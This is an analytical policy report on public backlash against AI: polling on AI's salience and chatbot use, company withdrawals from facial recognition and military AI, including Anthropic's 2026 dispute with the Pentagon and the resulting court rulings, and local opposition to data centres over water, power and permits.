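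Even 35% overstates the priority respondents give AI. The figures for those five issues add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three. A stricter question would put AI lower. In an April survey for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff had to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% picked AI or data centres, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living.

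The 6% figure from April and the 35% figure from October can't be compared directly. In April, staff guessed about voters and were limited to three answers, while in October, adults answered about themselves. Salience may well have risen during 2026, but these polls can't show by how much.

Data centres have given the issue more force at elections. In Gallup's October survey, 30% of registered voters called data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. A Pew survey that month, which included 3,917 registered voters, found that 61% dislike elected officials who support building data centres in their area, while 8% like such officials. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Republican voters disliked these officials by 44% to 14%. A candidate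 has little to gain from defending a data centre, even if few voters will vote on that issue alone.

An industry is only partly protected when few people treat it as a priority. European supermarkets, for example, dropped GM ingredients without any mass protest. AI companies are less likely to lose customers this way as long as their products are hard to replace.

### What use shows about consent

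ChatGPT alone has reached a billion monthly users, according to a Sensor Tower estimate reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them every day. Defenders of the industry can reasonably argue that people who hated AI would not use it daily.

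Some people find chatbots useful, but this pragmatic legitimacy has not turned into approval of the industry. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but the youngest adults are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% had little or no trust in it.

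People also have little choice about some of their AI use. Six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that appear by default above their search results. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, and some of their employers expect it.

People can freely choose to use a product and still wish it did not exist. Leonardo Bursztyn and three other economists found that American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it. The same students would have paid about $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up. AI may put people in a similar position. An applicant who refuses to use a chatbot still competes with applicants who use one, so refusing puts the applicant at a disadvantage without changing the job market. Nobody has published an equivalent experiment on chatbots at this scale, so the number of users who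 feel trapped in this way is unknown.

Heavy use makes it harder to win a ban on existing chatbots, because the ban would take away something half of American adults use. Harrison points out that people would keep the models they have under a pause. Similarly, users can oppose a new data centre without giving anything up.

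## Facial recognition and military AI: companies that withdrew under pressure

Employees and customers who object to what an AI company does can pressure it directly. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after its staff protested, and in 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell facial recognition to American police. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to drop two limits on military use, and the government tried to bar it from federal work.

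Each time a company withdrew, others were ready to supply what the buyer wanted. Police still use facial recognition to search for suspects, and the Pentagon uses far more AI than it did in 2018. Suppliers who refused sometimes changed the terms of the work but rarely reduced the amount.

### Unequal errors and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with those of other faces. Police mostly use it to search mugshots or other databases for people who resemble a suspect in a camera still. The software can return a plausible candidate even when the suspect is not in the database.

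The best-known evidence of bias is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They gave 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The worst program was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so the study did not show that police searches were biased. A 2019 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, came much closer to showing this. It covered 189 algorithms, many of which falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps.

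The best software has improved a lot since then. In NIST results from 2025, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in only 0.07% of searches of a database of 12 million people. But police do not always use the best software, and a blurred camera image is still harder to match than a mugshot. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the program that British police were using to search custody photographs. At one setting, it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women, the figure was 9.9%. The British government said it had bought a replacement.

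Wrong facial recognition matches have put innocent people in jail. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, because software had wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to an image of a shoplifter. By early 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The newspaper also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since police often do not tell defendants that they used the software.

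### The bans and the 2020 withdrawals

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. More than a dozen other cities followed. The bans applied only to local government, so federal agents in San Francisco could still use the technology.

The companies acted a year later, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely. Amazon had spent much of the previous year disputing research that found bias in the product. Microsoft then said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on the technology, which Congress has not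 done.

The companies lost little revenue from these decisions. Microsoft said it had no police customers for facial recognition to begin with, Amazon had only a few publicly known ones, and facial recognition was a tiny part of IBM's business. IBM's withdrawal was also narrower than it sounded. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build the British government a biometrics system that included face matching.

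### What lasted

Some governments reversed or relaxed their bans when crime rose. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's approval, then allowed it again in 2022 with accuracy requirements. New Orleans banned it in late 2020 and relaxed the ban 18 months later to allow its use for violent crimes. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of face-matching cameras for two years, despite the city's remaining limits.

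Elsewhere, police got around bans by asking other agencies to run face searches. Officers in Austin, Texas, obtained at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force after their city's ban. San Francisco police asked other agencies for help at least five times, without finding a match. These small numbers suggest that banning police use reduced searches considerably, though it didn't stop them entirely.

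Suppliers' withdrawals had much less effect, because specialist companies already had most of the market. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, kept selling to police throughout. In 2025 it won a contract worth up to several million dollars from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. That year ICE officers also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a photograph taken in the street. The government later disclosed that NEC supplied the app's face matching. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

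The most durable reform came from a lawsuit rather than a boycott. To settle Williams's suit, Detroit agreed in 2024 to pay him $300,000 and to stop arresting people based solely on a facial recognition match, though its police can still run searches.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to automatically detect people and vehicles in drone video. Google supplied some of the software under a small contract that executives hoped would lead to much larger ones. When employees learned of it, several thousand signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

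Google's staff had unusual leverage because AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But the staff had no power over the Pentagon, which continued the programme with other contractors. Palantir, a data analysis company, became the most important of them. In 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. American forces used Maven to help choose targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

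Google's restraint lasted less than seven years. In 2024, it dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. In February 2025, it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition for AI leadership. By the end of that year, military staff could use its Gemini model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

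Anthropic had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. It let them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

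In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a new clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy many kinds of personal data, and a model could combine them into a detailed file on every citizen.

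On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called the concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

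Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. A formal designation followed in early March. Congress had intended the main law Hegseth cited for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and there was no precedent for using it against an American company in a contract dispute.

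The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael later added that Anthropic had offered to grant exceptions to its limits if officials called for permission, an arrangement to which a commander could reasonably object. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

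That argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a weaker reason to forbid every contractor from dealing with the company. The government also acted as if it were less alarmed than the memorandum suggested. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April officials began discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity.

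### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could not sign new defence contracts but could keep working for other agencies (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

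Meanwhile, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's announcement. They told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the military, and even to write software for military systems under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

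Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. The two courts applied different statutes, but they also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives.

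Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not responded by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems.

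### OpenAI's agreement and the staff letters

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's. But OpenAI's published wording allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied its limit on autonomous weapons to existing law and Pentagon policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law permitted more. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

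Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had already signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic. Some of them later supported Anthropic in court, where 38 employees of large AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Within days of announcing the agreement, OpenAI amended it to prohibit the intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed. Staff, customers and outside critics were all complaining at the time, so nobody can tell which of them caused the change.

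In 2018, employees used a letter to persuade Google to leave Project Maven, but the letters in 2026 led, at most, to better wording in a contract that went ahead.

### How many users the boycott moved

The QuitGPT campaign urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. On 28 February, the day after the Pentagon deal, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295%, according to Sensor Tower data in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews in Apple's store rose by 775%. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time, according to The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows*.

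These figures cover only a few days and don't show the totals. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so deletions can quadruple without much effect on a product with hundreds of millions of users. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* gives the campaign's best-known number. OpenAI was then reporting more than 900 million weekly users, so even if all 700,000 left for good, it lost less than 0.1% of its weekly users.

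Surveys better show what people did afterwards. In the first week of March, 31% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 3% had used Claude, according to Ipsos (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that ran the survey with Ipsos, found that Claude's share rose to 4.4% in mid-March and was 4.3% in early April. The increase, roughly three and a half million people, is close to the limit of what the survey could detect, and Epoch AI cautions that it cannot attribute the increase to any event from these data.

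Claude's weekly use kept growing into the spring, from 4% of adults in February to 9% in May, according to Edison Research figures reported by PPC Land. But Google's Gemini went from 25% to 38% over the same months, even though Google was also supplying the Pentagon and had dropped its pledge on weapons. Most people who took up a new chatbot that spring therefore probably did not choose it because of military policy. Three weeks before the deal, Nolan (2026) had already reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that ChatGPT was losing market share.

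The boycott probably helped Anthropic more than it hurt OpenAI, because a few million users matter more to Claude, which 3% of adults use, than to ChatGPT, which 31% use. This was a favourable case for a consumer boycott of an AI company, since Claude does much the same things as ChatGPT and switching was easy.

### Losing the government without losing the public

Anthropic kept considerable public support after losing the government's. In a Morning Consult poll from late February, 53% of respondents said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, reports that Republicans who knew of the dispute were split, with 44% calling a penalty necessary and 39% calling it overreach. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies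 and Military Use* found that nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic in March. EMI Research Solutions (2026), however, found opinion evenly divided.

Public sympathy did little to protect Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the risks of doing business with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It may have overstated the loss out of self-interest, but the government is a large buyer with influence over thousands of contractors, and it could cause such losses within days. Lin's injunction limited the damage.

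The reverse happened to OpenAI, which gained a government contract and lost some customers. Government and public support can push a company in opposite directions, and in this dispute the government could make much stronger threats than users could. The government may punish a company that follows public opinion on military AI and pay a rival that doesn't.

Neither voters nor neighbours withdrew their consent from Anthropic, so the dispute is not a backlash in the usual sense. It matters here because any company that sets safety limits depends on the government's tolerance as well as the public's. Other AI companies now know the consequences that refusing the Pentagon can have.

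### When a rival takes over

A supplier's withdrawal reduces an activity if the buyer cannot find an adequate replacement. Buyers of facial recognition could find dozens of other suppliers, as NIST's list of 189 algorithms shows. Maven needed skills that few companies had in 2018, but the Pentagon had money and could wait for Palantir to develop them.

Frontier AI has fewer suppliers, so a refusal could have more effect there, at least for a while. The Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests replacing it was not trivial. If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model, or force a company to comply. The staff letter was an attempt to bring this about. It failed because one company's refusal makes the contract more attractive to the others, and a company that refuses alone loses the business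 without preventing the use.

Rules that bind the buyer avoid this problem. A police department under a city ban cannot get around it by changing vendors, and would have to ask a neighbouring department to run the search instead. Detroit's settlement applies whichever software its police use. For the military, the equivalent would be a law or treaty. The University of Maryland found that 74% of Americans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons after hearing arguments on both sides, down from 81% in 2024.

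Refusing can still be worthwhile for a company that does not want to take part, and it can draw attention to a question officials would prefer to settle privately. Few people outside the industry had heard of an "all lawful uses" clause before February 2026.

### Were the companies real targets?

Critics were right that facial recognition made more errors for some groups than for others, and some of the software in use still does. The known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches, but each did serious harm. The software was only partly the cause, because officers also failed to check the matches. Requiring other evidence addresses that failure directly, so it made sense to press for changes in police practice. Pressure on IBM, Amazon and Microsoft was more symbolic, since they supplied little of the software police used. For people who fear surveillance more than error,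 better software makes the problem worse, and only limits on its use would help.

The harms that worried Anthropic and its supporters could be far larger, though most have not happened yet. A model that can read everything an agency collects would make mass surveillance much cheaper, so AI is a real cause of that danger. Google's departure from Maven did not reduce it. The ChatGPT boycott was somewhat better targeted, because the terms of OpenAI's contract were part of the problem and OpenAI did change them. But the Pentagon set the policy of demanding all lawful uses, and cancelling subscriptions did not change that policy.

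Backlash stopped police from using facial recognition in some cities, though only temporarily in a few, and changed how Detroit's police use it. Other vendors took the business that the three companies gave up. In military AI, the work moved from Google to Palantir and from Anthropic to OpenAI. The main change in how the Pentagon may use AI is a clause about surveillance in OpenAI's contract.

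## Local opposition to data centres

Boycotts and staff letters did little to slow military AI, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. People who live near a planned data centre, a building full of servers for training and running AI models, are in a stronger position. The developer needs land, electricity and permits before it can build, and often has to get them from officials the neighbours elect.

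In the first half of 2026, opponents blocked or delayed at least 120 American data centre projects. New York paused permits for the largest data centres, and Texas stopped connecting new ones to its grid for several months. But projects rejected in one place often go ahead elsewhere, sometimes just outside the city limits, and the opposition has probably delayed frontier AI by only weeks so far. Most of the neighbours' complaints are accurate in some places and wrong in others.

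### The approvals a data centre needs

Zoning, the local rules on what people may build where, usually comes first. If the land is not already zoned for industry, elected officials have to rezone it, normally after a public hearing, which gives opponents their best chance to block the project. If the land is already zoned for industry, the council may never vote on the project.

The developer also needs a utility to supply the power, and often a grid operator to confirm that the lines can carry it. American utilities generally have a duty to serve any customer who meets their terms, so a regulator cannot easily turn a data centre away because people dislike it. States can attach conditions, however. A Texas law of 2025 made customers that draw 75 megawatts or more disclose details of their plans and accept cuts in supply when the grid is short, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm,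 explains. (One megawatt supplies roughly 800 American homes.)

Data centres get water from a city utility or from wells that the state has to approve. Their diesel generators and gas turbines need air permits. Developers don't legally need tax relief, but many states exempt servers from sales tax, and a developer may build elsewhere if a state doesn't.

Each agency that reviews a data centre project considers only its own part of it. When Arizona's utility regulator approved the power plant for a data centre called Project Baccara, one commissioner listed what the developer still needed, including a state air permit, a county construction permit and the agreement of a nearby air force base, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Vice Chair Walden Releases Statement on Project Baccara* (2026). Opponents therefore have several chances to stop a project, but may find no official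 responsible for deciding whether it should be built.

### Project Blue and the limits of a city's veto

In June 2025 Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell 290 acres of desert on the edge of Tucson to the developer Beale Infrastructure for a $3.6 billion data centre campus that reporters linked to Amazon. The county had already rezoned the land. The sale depended on Tucson annexing the site, because Beale wanted city water to cool the servers.

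The campus would have been the largest customer of both the city's water utility and Tucson Electric Power, according to This Is Tucson. Beale promised 3,000 construction jobs, 180 permanent ones and $10 million a year for the city from the first phase, as Murphy reported for a construction newsletter. Beale also offered to spend $100 million on the city's recycled water system and to save or supply more water than it used.

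Tucson residents objected to Project Blue's water use, the cost of its power and the non-disclosure agreements that officials had signed. On 6 August the council voted unanimously to end negotiations, and the crowd cheered. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) reports that council member Paul Cunningham saw no way to guarantee that ordinary customers would not pay for part of the power supply. Another member, Nikki Lee, had warned the day before that a refusal "removes us from the process entirely", according to New Project Media's *Tucson, AZ ends USD 3.6bn AWS-linked Project Blue, plans new regulations*.

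Lee was right. Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025) reports that Beale kept the site, left it under county jurisdiction and redesigned the campus to use air cooling with a closed water loop. Amazon then withdrew, apparently because of the new cooling system. In December 2025 the state regulator voted four to one to approve a contract for nearly 300 megawatts. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Approves TEP Energy Supply Agreement* (2025) quotes one commissioner as saying that the county had settled the zoning and that the utility had to serve every customer "without discrimination". The state's attorney general objected that the contract might let the utility and the data centre set their own rates without oversight.

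In May 2026 the state approved wells for the site. The law firm Gammage & Burnham (2026) presents the case as a lesson in how little control a city's land-use decisions give it over water. Construction is under way, and the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*).

Opponents did not stop the data centre, but they eliminated most of its planned water use. The first design needed an estimated 0.78 million gallons a day, or about 285 million a year. The well permits allow 31 million a year, about a ninth as much and roughly what 280 American homes use. The redesign relies on air cooling, which usually takes more electricity, so it somewhat strengthened the complaint about power. Tucson also lost the promised revenue and its place in the negotiations.

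Kunichoff reports that the argument has since spread to the nearby towns of Marana and Sahuarita and to Cochise County. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has proposed a $50 billion campus in Cochise County. A hearing is due on 9 December (Migoya, 2026, *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center*).

### How xAI built in Memphis

xAI had already shown in Memphis, Tennessee, how a company can build before opponents have anything to vote on. In June 2024 it announced that it would put a supercomputer called Colossus in an empty appliance factory in the south-west of the city. The land was already industrial, so the council had no rezoning to refuse, and several members learned of the project from the announcement. The machine was running within about four months.

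The local utility could supply only a fraction of the power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without an air permit. County health officials held that temporary equipment did not need a permit for its first year. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines with about 420 megawatts of combined capacity. Residents packed the public hearings. In July the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

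Boxtown, the neighbourhood nearest xAI's data centre in Memphis, is mostly Black and already had heavy industry around it. Its residents were experienced campaigners who had helped defeat a crude oil pipeline in 2021. They had leverage over the pipeline company because it needed to cross their land, but xAI needed nothing from them, and the city's mayor and chamber of commerce wanted the tax revenue. Suffolk County had been able to stop the Shoreham nuclear plant by withholding an evacuation plan, but Boxtown's residents had no similar way to block the data centre.

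Pressure had some effect in Memphis. The county's permit set emission limits, and xAI removed some turbines as grid power arrived. But for a second campus in the city, the company put its turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators also let them run at first as temporary equipment.

### Who counts the blocked projects

Most published totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that tracks local opposition across the United States. Its first summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered about two years up to March 2025. The totals have since grown quickly.

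| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **2023 to March 2025** | not given here | $64 billion |
| **All of 2025** | not given here | $156 billion |
| **January to March 2026** | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| **April to June 2026** | 45 | $68 billion |

*Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (The Online Citizen, 2026) gives the 2025 total, and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) gives the latest figures. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

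These totals are a weaker measure of lost capacity than they appear. They combine cancelled projects with postponed ones, and in the first summary only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked outright. A project like Project Blue can count as blocked after a council rejects it, even if it is later built. Data Center Watch sells its full data, according to its *Q1 2026*, so outsiders cannot easily check the list, and the organisation has some commercial interest in the risk looking large. Old totals are also still cited, such as the $64 billion in a law firm's overview from August 2026.

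A database kept by the climate news outlet Heatmap lists at least 25 data centre projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have drawn 4.7 gigawatts. Because it counts only cancellations, the database is a better guide than broader counts to what opponents have stopped for good, though some of the developers may have found other sites.

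### Moratoria in 2026

Legislators in 11 states had proposed halting data centre construction by March 2026, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). By August, the number of states had reached 15. Few of the bills advanced far. Maine's passed both chambers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*.

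On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts (North Dakota Legislature, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul instead acted by executive order (Hughes, 2026). Her order of 14 July stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for very large data centres unless the application was already complete. It lasts for up to a year while officials write common environmental standards.

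Hochul's moratorium on new hyperscale data centres is mainly a way of getting better terms from developers. According to her announcement (*First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, WebWire), projects may proceed once the standards are final. Data centres will have to pay more for electricity or supply their own, and the state will give towns a formula for calculating how much money to request from developers. Hochul also wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centres.

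Texas acted for a different reason. Developers there had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts, several times the state's peak demand (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Many of those requests are speculative, since a developer may apply in several places and build in one. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid and barred new connections until it was finished.

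About 300 large projects faced delays under Texas Governor Abbott's pause on data centre approvals, while many others fell outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). The research firm BNEF warned that Abbott's audit of data centres could hold up 49.8 gigawatts of load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). The grid operator, ERCOT, expected to finish the audit in December and to approve no large data centres before the November elections (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). By 18 November, the state's environmental regulators were reviewing permits again (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). The audit could help serious projects if it removes speculative requests ahead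 of them in the queue.

Counties and cities have gone further than the states. More than 100 local governments have adopted bans or restrictions (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). Most of the moratoria are pauses while officials write rules (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026). Some places now act before they receive a specific proposal. Independence County, Arkansas, did so because of its limited water, adopting a moratorium until 2031 (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026). In September, even Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

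A county's legal powers limit the strength of any moratorium it imposes on data centres. Hill County, in rural Texas, imposed one in May and repealed it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million. The county replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers, and its top official still called the episode a success (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit*).

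### Earlier limits in Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore

Three cities outside the United States restricted data centres years earlier, mostly because planners were running out of power or land.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It resumed approvals in 2022 with a small competition that favoured efficient designs, and in 2023 awarded 80 megawatts to four winners. In the meantime, developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which had almost no data centres in 2021 and more than a gigawatt built or planned in 2024. Johor has since begun turning away applicants because of its own water and power shortages.

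Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer halted new data centres for a year in 2019, then limited where they could be built and how much power they could use. In 2022 the Dutch government temporarily barred the largest data centres from most of the country, during a public dispute over a huge campus that Meta planned in the farming town of Zeewolde. Meta abandoned the plan that year.

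Ireland's grid operator said in 2022 that it expected to connect no new data centres around Dublin until 2028. Those that already had contracts kept growing. Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. In late 2025 the Irish regulator allowed new data centres to connect if they bring their own generation or batteries.

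Ireland's experience is relevant to the American moratoria because they also exempt projects that are far enough along. A pause of a year or two has little effect on near-term capacity if developers already hold permits for several years of construction.

### Water

Data centres account for little of the water used in the United States. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that American data centres evaporated about 17 billion gallons for cooling in 2023. The country withdraws more than 300 billion gallons from rivers and aquifers every day. The comparison is not exact, because farms and power stations return some of what they withdraw, but no reasonable adjustment would make data centres a large national user. The power stations that supply data centres consume about twelve times as much water as the cooling does, mostly away from the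 data centres themselves.

Data centres can use a large share of a single town's water. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal water in 2021. Concern about water use is most pressing in the desert. Michigan Public's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves* (2026) reports that residents of southern New Mexico were asking whether chile and pecan farms could coexist with a data centre campus called Project Jupiter. In a 2024 review of the industry, Virginia's legislative auditors found that most data centres there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

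The complaint about water use is sound where water is scarce and the data centre uses evaporative cooling. It is also the easiest complaint to address, as Project Blue's redesign showed.

### Electricity bills

Two respected sources appear to disagree about how rising demand affects electricity bills. One, a study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley, compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices rose less where demand grew more. A 10% increase in demand was associated with a fall of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the average retail price, probably because much of a bill pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much electricity people use, so a new customer shares that cost.

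PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in future years. Its independent market monitor attributed 49% of the cost of three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, or $23.1 billion, to existing and expected data centres. Every customer in the region pays a share of that.

Both findings can be correct. The Lawrence Berkeley study mostly covers a period when the grid had spare capacity, and it ends before the expensive auctions began to affect bills in June 2025. While there is spare capacity, a new customer helps spread existing costs. Once it runs out, a new customer forces the region to pay for scarce supply instead. Because an auction pays every power station the price of the last one needed, a modest increase in demand can raise the price paid to all of them.

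The effect on household bills depends on whether a region has power to spare and how its regulator divides the cost. Virginia's auditors concluded that the state's largest utility was charging data centres their fair share under existing rates. They still expected growth in demand to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, because new power stations would cost more than old ones. Data centres used about 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, and Pew expects consumption to rise 133% by 2030, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. As spare capacity disappears, the PJM result is likely to become more common.

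### Pollution and noise

A data centre that generates its own electricity with gas turbines exposes its neighbours to exhaust containing nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Data centres that take their power from the grid burn little on site apart from diesel in their backup generators.

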